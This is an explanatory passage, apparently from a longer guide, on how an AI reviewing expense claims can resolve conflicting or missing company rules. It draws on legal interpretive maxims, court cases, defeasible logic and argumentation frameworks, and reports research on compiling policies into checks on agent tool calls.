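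The maxims also apply only when rules actually conflict. Zorzetto gives the example of a park path where one sign bans dogs and another bans dogs on a short lead. The second sign is more specific, but it only restates part of the first sign's ban. An AI that always replaced the general rule with the specific one would wrongly conclude that dogs without a lead are allowed.

### When "more specific" has a definite meaning

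In *On Law and Justice* (1959), the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross sorted conflicts between two rules by how far the rules overlap. Let A be the cases that one rule covers and B the cases that the other covers. The examples are invented.

| Overlap | Sets | Example | More specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | A and B are identical | One text caps all staff meals at €50 a day, another at €60 | Neither |
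| One inside the other | B lies wholly within A | €180 for all hotels, €220 for hotels on client visits | The client-visit rule |
| Partial | A and B share some cases, and each has others of its own | €200 for hotels in Paris, €220 for hotels on client visits | Neither |

To identify the type, an AI can look for a case that only the first rule covers and a case that only the second covers. A conference in Paris falls only under the Paris limit, and a client visit in Lyon only under the client-visit limit. A client visit in Paris falls under both, and specificity can't settle which one applies. A language model asked to choose may still pick one, and it could defend either choice because Paris is only one city and client visits are only one kind of trip.

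In the expense case, version 4 covers all business trips in all countries, including every client visit. The Sales Travel Procedure therefore falls entirely within version 4's scope, and the procedure's €220 limit is more specific. If the procedure also covered freelance agents, to whom version 4 doesn't apply, the two scopes would overlap only partly, and the AI would have to compare the two rules just for employees.

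Partial overlaps are hard to find in advance, because two rules may seem unrelated until a situation arises in which both apply. Feis, in *Are in concreto Antinomies Predictable?*, discusses a driver who must stop at red lights and must not stop inside a military zone. The rules conflict only if there is a traffic light in the zone. Feis disputes the view of some legal theorists that readers can find such conflicts on paper by combining the conditions of each pair of rules. The textbook examples look obvious, Feis argues, only because someone has already found them. If Feis is right, even a thorough scan of a company's documents will miss some conflicts, and the AI will have to recognize them when a claim arrives.

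Whether a more specific rule applies also depends on how the AI classifies the facts. Linna and Linna warn that matching keywords isn't enough to choose the special law, because a consumer protection act, for example, applies only if the buyer is legally a consumer. For the hotel claim, the AI has to confirm that the trip was a client visit. Special laws often borrow provisions from the general law, with changes. The Sales Travel Procedure may likewise depend on version 4 for its rules on receipts, so the AI can't discard version 4 after choosing the higher limit.

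### When the maxims collide

The Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio asked what should happen when two maxims favour different rules. The company examples are invented.

| Collision | Bobbio's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher against later | The higher rule | A newer memo from the head of sales doesn't override the board's ban on gifts to officials |
| Specific against later | Usually the specific rule | An old limit for trade fairs survives a new general limit |
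| Higher against specific | No settled answer | The board bans all gifts, but a regional procedure allows calendars |

When a higher, general rule conflicts with a lower, more specific one, the higher rule should in principle apply, because otherwise a lower office could escape any policy by writing a narrow exception. But judges often let a reasonable exception stand, since fairness can require treating different cases differently.

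Sometimes none of the maxims helps, for example when one document contains two different meal caps for the same people. Bobbio thought an interpreter could disregard one rule, disregard both, or reinterpret them so that both can apply. *Reading Law* (2012), a handbook by the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, recommends applying neither rule. That would work badly for expenses, because an AI that ignored both caps would have no limit to apply.

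The later-rule maxim is stronger in some conflicts than in others. In a conference presentation, Quintero argues that almost nothing can justify setting it aside when two rules are completely incompatible. If the later rule is also more specific, the later-rule and specific-rule maxims reinforce each other. If the earlier rule is more specific, it may prevail, depending on the circumstances.

Canon 53 of the Catholic Church's 1983 Code of Canon Law puts specificity before recency when decrees conflict. A specific decree prevails over a general one on the matters it specifically covers. If both are equally specific or equally general, the later one prevails to the extent of the conflict. Partial overlaps remain doubtful, because rules such as the Paris limit and the client-visit limit aren't obviously "equally" specific. A company that borrows the canon could replace its "equally specific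 or equally general" condition with "if neither is more specific".

### Why an earlier specific rule usually survives

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Morton v. Mancari* (1974). A 1934 law gave qualified Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that dealt with the tribes. A 1972 law banned racial discrimination in most federal jobs without mentioning the preference. When the bureau extended the preference to promotions, other employees sued, arguing that the 1972 law had repealed it. A lower court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

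The Court looked for evidence of what Congress had wanted:

- In 1964, when Congress banned discrimination by private employers, it exempted tribes and allowed businesses near reservations to prefer Native Americans. It left both exemptions in place in 1972.
- Three months after passing the 1972 law, Congress created two new preferences for Native Americans, in teacher training.
- The hiring preference had coexisted for years with presidential orders against discrimination in government jobs, and the 1972 law largely turned those orders into statute.

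The Court also relied on a general presumption that "a specific statute will not be controlled or nullified by a general one", whichever came first, unless the legislature clearly intended otherwise. Without evidence of that intention, the two laws must be irreconcilable before a court may find that the later one repealed the earlier one without saying so. In 1976, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same presumption when it held that a later securities law offering a wider choice of courts did not override an old rule on where people can sue national banks.

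A specific rule that survives a conflict with a general rule is an exception to it, and the general rule still governs everything else. For example, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, had to reconcile two provisions on how long funds stayed available. The general provision, which covered programs under about 20 laws, set a deadline of 30 September 1979. The specific one gave a job-training program until 30 September 1980. GAO applied the 1980 date to that program and the 1979 date to the others. A "notwithstanding" clause in the job-training law supported this reading.

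An earlier specific rule is less likely to survive a later one on the same special subject. The Ninth Circuit's *Preston v. Heckler* (1984) observes that courts seem more willing to find that a law on Native Americans has been implicitly repealed when the later law is also about Native Americans. New rules can also replace an old one by covering its whole field. In July 2025, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held 4–3 that later abortion laws had implicitly repealed a law from 1849, because they regulated the subject so thoroughly that the legislature must have meant to replace the old law. One dissenting judge accused the majority of substituting its own preferences for the law.

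### Which limit applies to the hotel claim

The higher-rule maxim doesn't settle the salesperson's claim, because the finance director approved both texts and the company hasn't ranked policies above procedures. Applying the later rule, version 4, gives €540, but applying the more specific rule, the Sales Travel Procedure, gives €630.

The traditional answer is €630, because an earlier specific rule usually prevails over a later general one. The documents' history also supports this answer, as history supported the preference in *Mancari*. The procedure had applied alongside version 3's lower general limit since 2024. Version 4 raised the general limit, and nothing in it suggests that finance also wanted to cut the sales limit.

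The payout would instead be €540 if there were evidence that the finance director meant version 4 to cover client visits, such as the words "one hotel limit for all staff, including sales" in the approval minutes.

If the finance director approved the €220 limit only because €150 was too low for city hotels, the increase to €180 may also have made the exception unnecessary. This is weaker evidence than the minutes, because €180 may still be too low for hotels near clients.

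### Departments may not know each other's rules

Courts presume that a legislature knows its existing statutes, so they can treat its silence about an old exception as a decision to keep it. This presumption is partly a fiction, even in the US Congress. In 2013, the law professors Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman published a survey of 137 congressional staff who draft legislation. The drafters knew and used some of the judges' interpretive rules, but others didn't match how they worked. For example, judges often assume that a word means the same thing in different statutes, but drafters said this consistency was difficult because the work is divided among committees. Judges also try to avoid readings that make a word redundant, but drafters sometimes repeat themselves on purpose to satisfy an interested group.

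Departments in a company may know even less about each other's documents, which is probably why the University of South Florida came to require two different forms for the same discrimination report. If the finance director forgot about the sales procedure when she signed version 4, we can't infer from her silence whether she wanted to keep it.

This weakens the argument for the later rule more than the argument for the specific one. Recency matters because a later text shows what the rule-maker now wants, but someone who forgot about client visits made no new decision about them. Whoever set the €220 limit did think about client visits, so the reason for preferring the specific rule still holds. But in companies, preferring specific rules also rewards departments for writing narrow exceptions, which can outlast their purpose if nobody reviews them.

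If a company records which related documents an approver saw, it doesn't have to presume that the approver knew about them. If the file for version 4 lists the Sales Travel Procedure, the finance director probably left that procedure unchanged on purpose. Otherwise, the AI can pay the €540 that both texts support and recommend that she approve the remaining €90, giving the reasons for and against.

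### Do the maxims decide anything?

The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn raised a broader objection in 1950. He arranged 28 pairs of opposing interpretive rules, known as canons, under the headings "thrust" and "parry". For example, one canon requires judges to give effect to every word of a statute, while its opposite lets them ignore words that drafters included by mistake or that contradict the rest. Llewellyn concluded that the canons can't decide a case by themselves, since a judge can usually find one for either side. A finance manager could use the maxims in the same way, citing recency to pay €540 or specificity to pay €630.

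Scalia replied in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997) that most of these pairs don't contradict each other, because the second canon usually states an exception to the first. In his view, a canon is one indication of meaning, and stronger indications can outweigh it. Other defenders add that canons make decisions more predictable if judges apply them consistently, even when the drafters didn't have them in mind.

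These replies are convincing when a specific rule conflicts with a later one, because lawyers broadly agree on which usually wins and why. They are much less convincing when a higher rule conflicts with a specific one, since Bobbio found no settled order for that case. An AI should choose the maxim before it calculates the payouts, so that the amounts don't influence its choice. The finance office can then check whether the AI also applies the specific rule when that rule gives the employee less.

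### Doubt counts against the drafter

When one side writes a contract and the other can only accept it, courts may interpret a term with two reasonable meanings in the way that is worse for the drafter, who could have written it more clearly (*contra proferentem*). The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms requires the interpretation most favourable to the consumer when the meaning of a term in a written consumer contract is in doubt.

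The same reasoning applies to policies that a company shows to customers or staff. If one page of a shop's website allows returns within 30 days and another within 14, the shop should accept a return on day 20 because it wrote both pages. Similarly, if the salesperson read the Sales Travel Procedure before booking, that is another argument for €630.

US courts generally use this rule only after other methods have failed to settle the meaning. It has little relevance to a dispute between two departments over a budget, since the company wrote the text for itself. It also shouldn't benefit a head of sales who claims expenses under an unclear procedure that she drafted.

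### What interpretive rules do to an AI's judgments

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether legal canons make language models more consistent. Five open models judged whether AI replies in real conversations complied with 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, rewritten as rules. Without guidance, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules.

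The researchers measured disagreement as entropy. If a share *p* of the models answers yes, the score is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Five matching answers score 0, a 4–1 split scores 0.72, and a 3–2 split scores 0.97.

They then chose the five rules with the most disagreement and had the models judge 5,000 conversations under each. The models did this once without guidance and once with each of 12 interpretive instructions, most adapted from individual canons in *Reading Law*. One instruction was to prioritize the specific over the general.

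| Rule, shortened | No guidance | Specific over general | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The specificity instruction reduced disagreement by 5% to 22%. The best instruction for each rule reduced it by 25% to 33%, but no instruction was best for all five rules, and a few instructions slightly increased disagreement. An instruction can also create disagreement where the models previously agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 instructions removed more disagreement from disputed conversations, on average, than it added to undisputed ones.

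The experiment shows that leaving out interpretive guidance isn't neutral. On average, all five models leaned towards broad readings based on a rule's purpose. The strength of that tendency varied, so two suppliers' models could read the same policy differently. Agreement doesn't mean that the models were right, however, and the results don't show that models can resolve a conflict like the one in the expense case. The models judged one short rule at a time, so the specificity instruction had little to apply to.

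Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. In a separate test, He and colleagues had one model judge five other rules under all 12 instructions and measured how much its answers varied. Another model then reworded the rules to reduce that variation. The best rewrites that kept the original meaning cut the average variation score by 72% to 95%. For example, the score for a rule to "minimize long-term risks for humanity" fell from 0.337 to 0.016 when the new wording required the reply to "prioritize actions that reduce" those risks.

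Seven people checked whether the rewrites had changed the rules' meaning and found that some of them had. One rejected version of the rule on long-term risks required every reply to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety. If an AI proposes a clearer hotel clause for version 4, the finance director also has to check that the meaning hasn't changed, because the clause could set the wrong limit even if every model interprets it the same way.

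## Encode rules, exceptions and priorities in formal logic

If the finance director rules that the Sales Travel Procedure prevails on client visits, the company will want its payment software to apply that ruling to every later claim. Someone must then write both hotel rules, and the priority between them, in a form the software can process. The choice of logic matters because classical logic, the kind in most textbooks, allows any conclusion to be derived when two rules contradict each other.

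### Why classical logic fails

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a program derives "the limit is €180" from version 4 and "the limit is not €180" from the procedure. It can then reason as follows:

1. The limit is €180.
2. So either the limit is €180 or the company owes the salesperson a car. (An "or" statement is true if either half is.)
3. The limit is not €180.
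4. So the company owes the salesperson a car.

Every step is valid, and the same steps would prove any other claim, such as that she owes the company a car. One unresolved conflict about hotels would therefore make the program's answers about leave and purchasing useless too.

Exceptions are also a problem because classical logic is *monotonic*, which means that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. In everyday reasoning, new information can make us withdraw a conclusion. In an example from the legal theorist Sartor, we conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Likewise, an expense reviewer applies the €180 limit to a hotel bill until she learns that the trip was a client visit. *Formalism and interpretation in the logic of law* observes that exceptions and conflicting conclusions are common in legal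 reasoning but were long taboo in logic.

A drafter could avoid the problem by writing every exception into the general rule, but she would have to edit that rule whenever a department adopted a new procedure.

### The parts of a defeasible theory

The philosopher Donald Nute originated defeasible logic, in which a rule holds until something stronger defeats it. *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, by Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, describes the logic's five parts. The expense examples are invented.

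| Part | Symbol | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | None | States something beyond dispute | hotel |
| Strict rule | → | Allows no exceptions | hotel → lodging |
| Defeasible rule | ⇒ | Holds unless contrary evidence defeats it | hotel ⇒ cap180 |
| Defeater | ⇝ | Blocks a conclusion without proving the opposite | fraudAlert ⇝ ¬payNow |
| Priority | > | Ranks one rule above another | salesRule > generalRule |

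The symbol ¬ means "not". In the defeater example, a fraud alert stops the program from concluding that it should pay now, but doesn't prove that it should refuse.

A conclusion *q* is *defeasibly proved*, written +∂*q*, if it follows from facts and strict rules alone, written +Δ*q*. Otherwise the program has to establish three things:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule for *q* applies, because the program has proved all of the rule's conditions.
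2. Facts and strict rules alone do not prove ¬*q*.
3. Every rule for ¬*q* either has a condition that the program can't prove or loses to a stronger rule for *q* that applies.

In symbols, let *A*(*r*) be the conditions of rule *r*, *R*[¬*q*] all the rules against *q*, including defeaters, and *R*sd[*q*] the strict and defeasible rules for *q*. A minus sign means that the program has shown that no such proof exists. The three requirements are then:

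1. ∃*r* ∈ *R*sd[*q*] ∀*a* ∈ *A*(*r*): +∂*a*
2. −Δ¬*q*
3. ∀*s* ∈ *R*[¬*q*]: either ∃*a* ∈ *A*(*s*): −∂*a*, or ∃*t* ∈ *R*sd[*q*] with *t* > *s* and ∀*a* ∈ *A*(*t*): +∂*a*

Rules that support a conclusion can together defeat the rules against it, even if no single rule defeats them all. In an example from Antoniou and colleagues, a platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which suggests that it is a mammal, but it lays eggs and has a bill, which suggests that it isn't. If the monotreme rule is stronger than the egg rule and the fur rule is stronger than the bill rule, the program concludes that the platypus is a mammal.

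### The hotel claim, line by line

The salesperson's claim supplies two facts, *hotel* and *visit*. Each policy text needs two rules, one for its own cap and one that excludes the other cap:

| Rule | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | Version 4 | hotel ⇒ cap180 |
| g2 | Version 4 | hotel ⇒ ¬cap220 |
| p1 | Sales Travel Procedure | hotel, visit ⇒ cap220 |
| p2 | Sales Travel Procedure | hotel, visit ⇒ ¬cap180 |

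The program needs rules g2 and p2, even though they look redundant. Priorities in this logic only work between rules with opposite conclusions, and the program treats "cap180" and "cap220" as unrelated names. Without g2 and p2, it would accept both caps at once, and a priority between g1 and p1 would have no effect.

The program can now derive the result, first without a priority and then with the procedure ranked higher:

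| Step | No priority | p1 > g2 and p2 > g1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | +∂hotel, +∂visit | +∂hotel, +∂visit |
| 2. Strict proof of either cap or its opposite | None | None |
| 3. Is the cap €220? | p1 applies, but so does g2, and p1 isn't stronger: −∂cap220 | p1 defeats g2: +∂cap220 |
| 4. Is the cap €180? | g1 applies, but so does p2, and g1 isn't stronger: −∂cap180 | g1 can't defeat p2: −∂cap180 |
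| 5. Payout | No accepted cap | 3 × min(€210, €220) = €630 |

If the finance director prefers version 4, the policy office reverses the two priorities and the payout becomes €540, without changing the rules. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) studies this way of changing a result.

For a conference trip, nothing in the data supports *visit*, so the program proves −∂visit, ignores p1 and p2, and applies the €180 cap. It also wrongly applies the cap if a salesperson who did visit a client leaves that box on the claim form empty. Prakken and Sartor (2015), in *Law and Logic*, warn against treating unproved facts as false when the law requires specific grounds for concluding that they are false. For example, a benefits office may need proof that someone is unmarried. The expense form should therefore require a yes or no, and the program should stop if it gets neither.

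Computing time is rarely an obstacle. As the title of *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* indicates, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set, at least for rules without variables. Antoniou and colleagues mention a system that can handle hundreds of thousands of defeasible rules.

### Arguments that attack each other

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a more abstract method. It ignores what the arguments contain and considers only which ones attack which others. Suppose the company has already decided that its sales procedure prevails on client visits, and a reviewer considers three arguments:

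- **A:** Version 4 limits the room rate to €180.
- **B:** The trip was a client visit, so the €220 limit applies instead. B attacks A.
- **C:** The client had cancelled before the salesperson left, so the trip was not a client visit. C attacks B.

Dung's *grounded extension* is the most cautious set of arguments to accept. To compute it, the program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, here only C. It rejects B because C attacks it. It then accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected, which adds A. Another round changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C} and the cap is €180. In symbols, if *F*(*S*) is the set of arguments that *S* defends against every attack, then *F*(∅) = {C}, *F*({C}) = {A, C} and *F*({A, C}) = {A, C}.

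In the real claim, the client didn't cancel and the company hasn't decided which text prevails. A and B therefore attack each other, C is absent, and the program has no unattacked argument to start from. The grounded extension is empty, which matches the result of the defeasible derivation without a priority.

Other methods choose which conflicting rules to keep. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) draws each rule as a point and links the rules that conflict. In one example, a shop assistant must answer the phone immediately but must also serve customers at the till from 10 to 11. Software colours the points so that no two linked points share a colour, which means that rules of the same colour are compatible. It then compares the colours to find the most important set of rules, and can judge importance by authority,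 recency or specificity. A more advanced version can restrict a rule instead of dropping it, so the assistant might answer the phone except while serving.

Joyce proves that the method always produces an *admissible* set, one that has no internal conflicts and counters every attack on its members. This guarantee is weak for the hotel claim because A and B attack each other, so {A} and {B} are both admissible and the proof gives no reason to choose one over the other. The method is better suited to a robot that must act at once than to a finance office that can ask for clarification.

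### Priorities that need their own reasons

So far, someone has had to give the program its priorities. In 1997 Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor published a system that derives priorities from arguments, which other arguments can defeat. It tests a claim as a dialogue, and an argument is justified if its proponent can always leave the opponent with no further move. For the hotel claim, the dialogue might run as follows:

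1. The proponent argues for €220 because the trip was a client visit.
2. The opponent argues for €180 because version 4 covers all hotels.
3. The proponent replies that the procedure prevails because it is more specific.
4. The opponent replies that version 4 prevails because it is later.

The proponent now needs a rule that ranks specificity above recency. If the program doesn't have one, the proponent has no move left and the €220 cap is not justified. An argument for the €180 cap fails in the same way with the roles reversed, so neither cap is justified.

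Lawyers usually prefer an earlier specific rule to a later general one, but the program can't use that convention until someone encodes it. If the finance director adopts the convention for expense limits, the proponent can make a fifth move, and the payout is €630.

*Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences* shows a similar deadlock in American law. A lender who has possession of a ship wants to know whether her claim on it is secure against other creditors. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, possession is enough, but the Ship Mortgage Act requires her to file a document. The code is later, but the act ranks higher because it is federal law. The maxims that later law prevails and that higher law prevails therefore block each other, and no conclusion follows. *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* extends Dung's method so that it too can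 include arguments about which of two other arguments is preferable.

This deadlock is a useful signal for a company's AI to ask a person, however much effort that takes. The signal doesn't depend on how confident a language model sounds, and it shows which rule is missing. The AI can ask the finance director, "When a later general limit conflicts with an earlier specific one, which applies?" Her answer settles this claim and every similar one.

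A program can also fail to reach a conclusion because it lacks facts, and then it should ask someone else. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether police may share data under EU law and handles the two situations differently. If no rule applies, the system asks the user for the details most likely to lead to a decision, but if rules contradict each other, it records the conflict for an expert. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect most contradictions to come from badly encoded rules or missing exceptions, so the policy office should check the encoding before asking the finance director for a ruling.

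### A program for Italian criminal law

Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, encoded parts of the Italian Criminal Code in answer set programming, a language whose solver finds every consistent outcome of a set of rules. They first used the three maxims to rank conflicting court rulings, but the maxims sometimes clashed. In 2008, Italy's highest criminal court classed neck pain as an illness, and causing an illness counts as personal injury. In 2022, a lower court in Bari held that neck pain is only pain. The Bari ruling is later, but the 2008 ruling comes from a higher court, so the program reports a contradiction.

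The researchers wrote the one-line check for this contradiction after they had found the two rulings. It will detect the same contradiction in new cases, but a program like this can't warn a company about a conflict that nobody has encoded.

The program handles vague terms by listing possible meanings. Whether a thief committed robbery or the lesser crime of snatch theft can depend on how tightly the stolen object was attached to the victim, but the law gives no measure of tightness. The program produces one outcome for each level of tightness, and evidence such as a photograph can rule some of them out. A company could treat "reasonable laundry costs" the same way. If a claim is payable under every plausible meaning, the AI can approve it. Otherwise, a person decides.

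The program can also explain its results. In 30 test cases, it took an average of 0.078 seconds to write out a chain of reasons and 1.65 seconds to draw a diagram. People translated the law by hand, which was the slow part. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to encode the idea of an object's attachment to the body, it instead wrote a rule about whether the thief had gained control of the object.

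### Policies compiled into tool checks

A company can also use encoded rules to check an AI agent's tool calls. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns policy documents into code for each tool before the agent is deployed. While the agent works, this code checks every action before it happens. The results on an airline policy were encouraging but preliminary.

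Later systems use τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that in some tasks the agent must refuse a request that breaks the policy, and in others it must carry out a permitted change correctly. Both kinds of task matter because a check that blocked everything would prevent every violation but also stop permitted changes.

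*NOMOS* measures the errors a language model makes when it writes the checks. The model proposed 79 rules for the airline and 53 for the shop, counting duplicates from repeated runs. Simple automatic tests found that 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules could not work as written. For example, the shop's policy requires agents to authenticate customers first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools used to authenticate them, so no agent could have helped a customer.

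After repairs and the removal of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. They had a large effect on the agent's state-changing actions, such as cancelling a booking:

| Policy | Violations without checks | Violations with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 actions (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Shop | 188 of 611 actions (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The violation rate depends on how the researchers read the policy. With a more permissive reading of the airline's rule on customer confirmation, the rate without checks was 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

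A rule can also pass every structural test and still have the wrong meaning. The telecoms policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before they request payment, but the model wrote a rule that bans payment requests while a bill is overdue. The researchers found the error by running the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks that the agent had completed successfully. A company can likewise test new rules on last year's approved claims before putting them into effect.

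Careful review can produce a working rule set of moderate size. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted rules for all three τ²-bench policies and people corrected them, producing 45 rules in 583 lines of code. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model wrote 16 airline rules in one call, and they passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests.

All of these tests give the agent one policy for each business. A compiler given both version 4 and the Sales Travel Procedure might produce a check for each cap, and the stricter check would block any payment above €540. Version 4 would then prevail even though nobody at the company had decided that it should.

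### How accurately models translate rules

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, tested how well language models translate legal text into a defeasible logic that also marks obligations, prohibitions and permissions. They used 22 passages on complaints from an Australian telecoms code, which experts had already translated into 52 rules. The best overall result came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with extra training on similar passages. It wrote 45 rules, of which 36 fully matched an expert rule (80% precision). Almost a third of the experts' rules had no full match (69% recall).

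Models newer than GPT-4o probably do better, but it is still worth checking for the same kinds of error. One translation listed four situations in which a company may close a complaint but omitted the rule that it may not do so otherwise. Models also lost cross-references. They created a condition such as "the company complied with clause (c)" but did not use it when translating clause (c), so the program could never show that the condition was met.

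The scoring was also too strict in places, because it penalized correct rules that the experts had left out. Experts often disagree with each other as well. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders separately translated the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning. After they agreed on a vocabulary, between 26% and 53% matched. Only a court can say which reading of legislation is right, but a company can ask the policy owner, who should therefore approve the encoded rule as well as the text.

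Every model in the telecoms test correctly labelled what was obligatory, forbidden or permitted. *PolicyKG* (2026) reports weaker results on 443 rules from institutional policies. Mistral 7B, a small open model, labelled 86.9% of them correctly, while a simple statistical classifier that counts words reached 90.3%. Mistral recognized only 65.3% of the permissions. It labelled 22 of the 75 as obligations, partly because "may" can express either permission or possibility. A program that made this mistake with "staff may book through the travel desk" would reject every claim for hotels that employees had booked themselves.

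### When the effort pays

Manual encoding is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. At that rate, 300 pages of policy would take one coder 60 to 75 working days. Having a model draft the rules saves much of the typing, but someone still has to compare each rule with the clause it encodes.

The encoded rules need upkeep for as long as the program runs. If the finance director signs version 5 with its €200 limit and nobody updates g1, the program will keep applying €180. Each encoded rule should therefore carry the clause number and dates from the policy register, and the office should publish the text and the code together. Adding caps also creates more work, because each cap needs a rule to exclude each of the others. Two caps need two such rules, but five need 5 × 4 = 20, which software should generate.

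Vague terms limit what a company can usefully encode. A program can check that a claim has a receipt and arrived within 90 days, but someone has to judge whether a dinner was "reasonable" and enter the answer as a fact. Prakken and Sartor report that rule-based systems have worked well for processing benefit applications, where they greatly reduced errors by officials who didn't know all the regulations or couldn't handle complicated conditions.

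Hotel limits, filing deadlines and approval thresholds are good candidates for encoding because they have clear conditions and apply to many claims. If encoding and testing the hotel rules takes 40 hours and the program saves a reviewer five minutes per claim, the company recovers the time after 480 claims, not counting upkeep. Encoding a relocation policy that three employees use each year would never save as much time as it takes, so the company can leave it as text for a person to interpret.

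## Handle questions that no document answers

A rule set can show that two hotel limits conflict, but it can't supply a limit that nobody wrote. Suppose the salesperson attends a training course in May 2026 and rents an apartment for five nights instead of a hotel room. She pays €170 a night plus a €100 cleaning fee, a total of €950, or €190 a night. The Sales Travel Procedure doesn't apply because she isn't visiting a client. Version 4 caps hotel rates at €180 a night, and no approved text mentions apartments.

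### Is it really a gap?

The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin defined gaps exactly in their 1971 book *Normative Systems*. For any action, one can list every combination of the circumstances that the rule-maker treated as relevant to it. A combination for which the rules give no answer is a *normative gap*.

Their main example, also described in *Legal Indeterminacy* (Navarro and Rodríguez, 2014), concerns someone who obtained land from a person who didn't own it. Two articles of Argentina's old Civil Code dealt with whether she had to return it to the owner. It mattered whether the person who transferred the land acted in good faith, whether she did, and whether she gave something in exchange, so there were eight possible cases. *The Uncertain Limits of Law* (Navarro, 2018) explains that lawyers thought she had to return the land in seven of them. The articles gave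 no answer for the eighth, in which both people acted in good faith and she gave something in exchange. One well-known lawyer argued that she could keep the land in that case, and another argued that she had to return it.

The same method works for lodging, here with two circumstances:

| Lodging | Client visit | Other trip |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | €180 or €220 (conflict) | €180 |
| Apartment | No rule | No rule |

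Software can draw up such grids and flag the empty cells before any claim arrives. But a grid contains only the circumstances someone listed. If the policy office had never thought of apartments, the grid would have one row and look complete.

Alchourrón and Bulygin also warned that a gap in two articles isn't necessarily a gap in the whole Civil Code, because another article may cover the case. An AI that searches for "apartment" and finds nothing has even weaker evidence of a gap. It should use the register to list every text in force on travel, try other words such as "flat" and "short-term rental", and read the definitions in full. Several other situations can look like a gap:

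| Situation | What the AI finds on a closer look | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Failed search | A definition: "'Hotel' includes any paid lodging" | Apply the €180 limit |
| Grant of discretion | "Managers decide on lodging for training courses" | Ask her manager |
| Vague term | "Hotels and similar lodging" | Look for evidence of what "similar" covers |
| Missing fact | A receipt that doesn't show what kind of lodging it was | Ask the salesperson |

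The last two rows match a distinction that *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) takes from *Normative Systems*. In a gap of knowledge, someone doesn't know enough about the facts. In a gap of recognition, the facts are clear but the rule's wording is too vague to classify them.

Rule-makers also leave many things unregulated because they don't care about them. Navarro's example is a neighbour who demands that you paint your car in his favourite colour. A judge can reject the demand, unless you sold him the car and the contract specified the colour. Some legal philosophers think that separating a real gap from such cases takes a moral judgement. Navarro argues that the only relevant judgement is the rule-maker's choice of what to regulate. On that view, the apartment is a real gap because the company has chosen to regulate what it pays for lodging, while the colour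 of the salesperson's suitcase isn't a gap because the company hasn't chosen to regulate it.

### What silence permits

A *closure rule* supplies an answer wherever the other rules give none. The best known is that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought this rule was true by definition and prevented gaps wherever the law is silent. If no law gives someone a right to a service, she has no such right, and a judge must reject her claim.

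Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, objects that a definition can't decide a case. If "permitted" only means "not forbidden", the rule reduces to "what isn't forbidden isn't forbidden". Barca (2020), in *Mind the (legal) gap*, separates this weak permission from strong permission, in which a rule permits the action. Silence gives strong permission only if someone with authority has adopted a closure rule. Argentina has one in Article 19 of its constitution, and criminal law commonly has a similar rule that there is no crime without a law. Ordinary disputes between two people are different because a right for one is a wrong for the other, so silence doesn't settle the dispute for either of them.

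Barca also reports a reply from other scholars, who argue that the two kinds of permission are equivalent in practice because judges have a duty to reject any claim that no rule supports. But these scholars describe that duty as a rule that particular legal systems happen to have, so a company can't assume that it has the same rule.

In the apartment case, no rule forbade the salesperson to rent the apartment. It doesn't follow that the company must pay for it, or that it may refuse. The company needs to adopt a closure rule for payments, and it has at least four to choose from:

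| Closure rule | Result for the apartment |
|---|---|
| What is not forbidden is allowed | €950, if the rule covers payments as well as conduct |
| What is not authorized is forbidden | €0 |
| Reason from the nearest rule | 5 × min(€190, €180) = €900 |
| Follow past rulings | Depends on what finance decided before |

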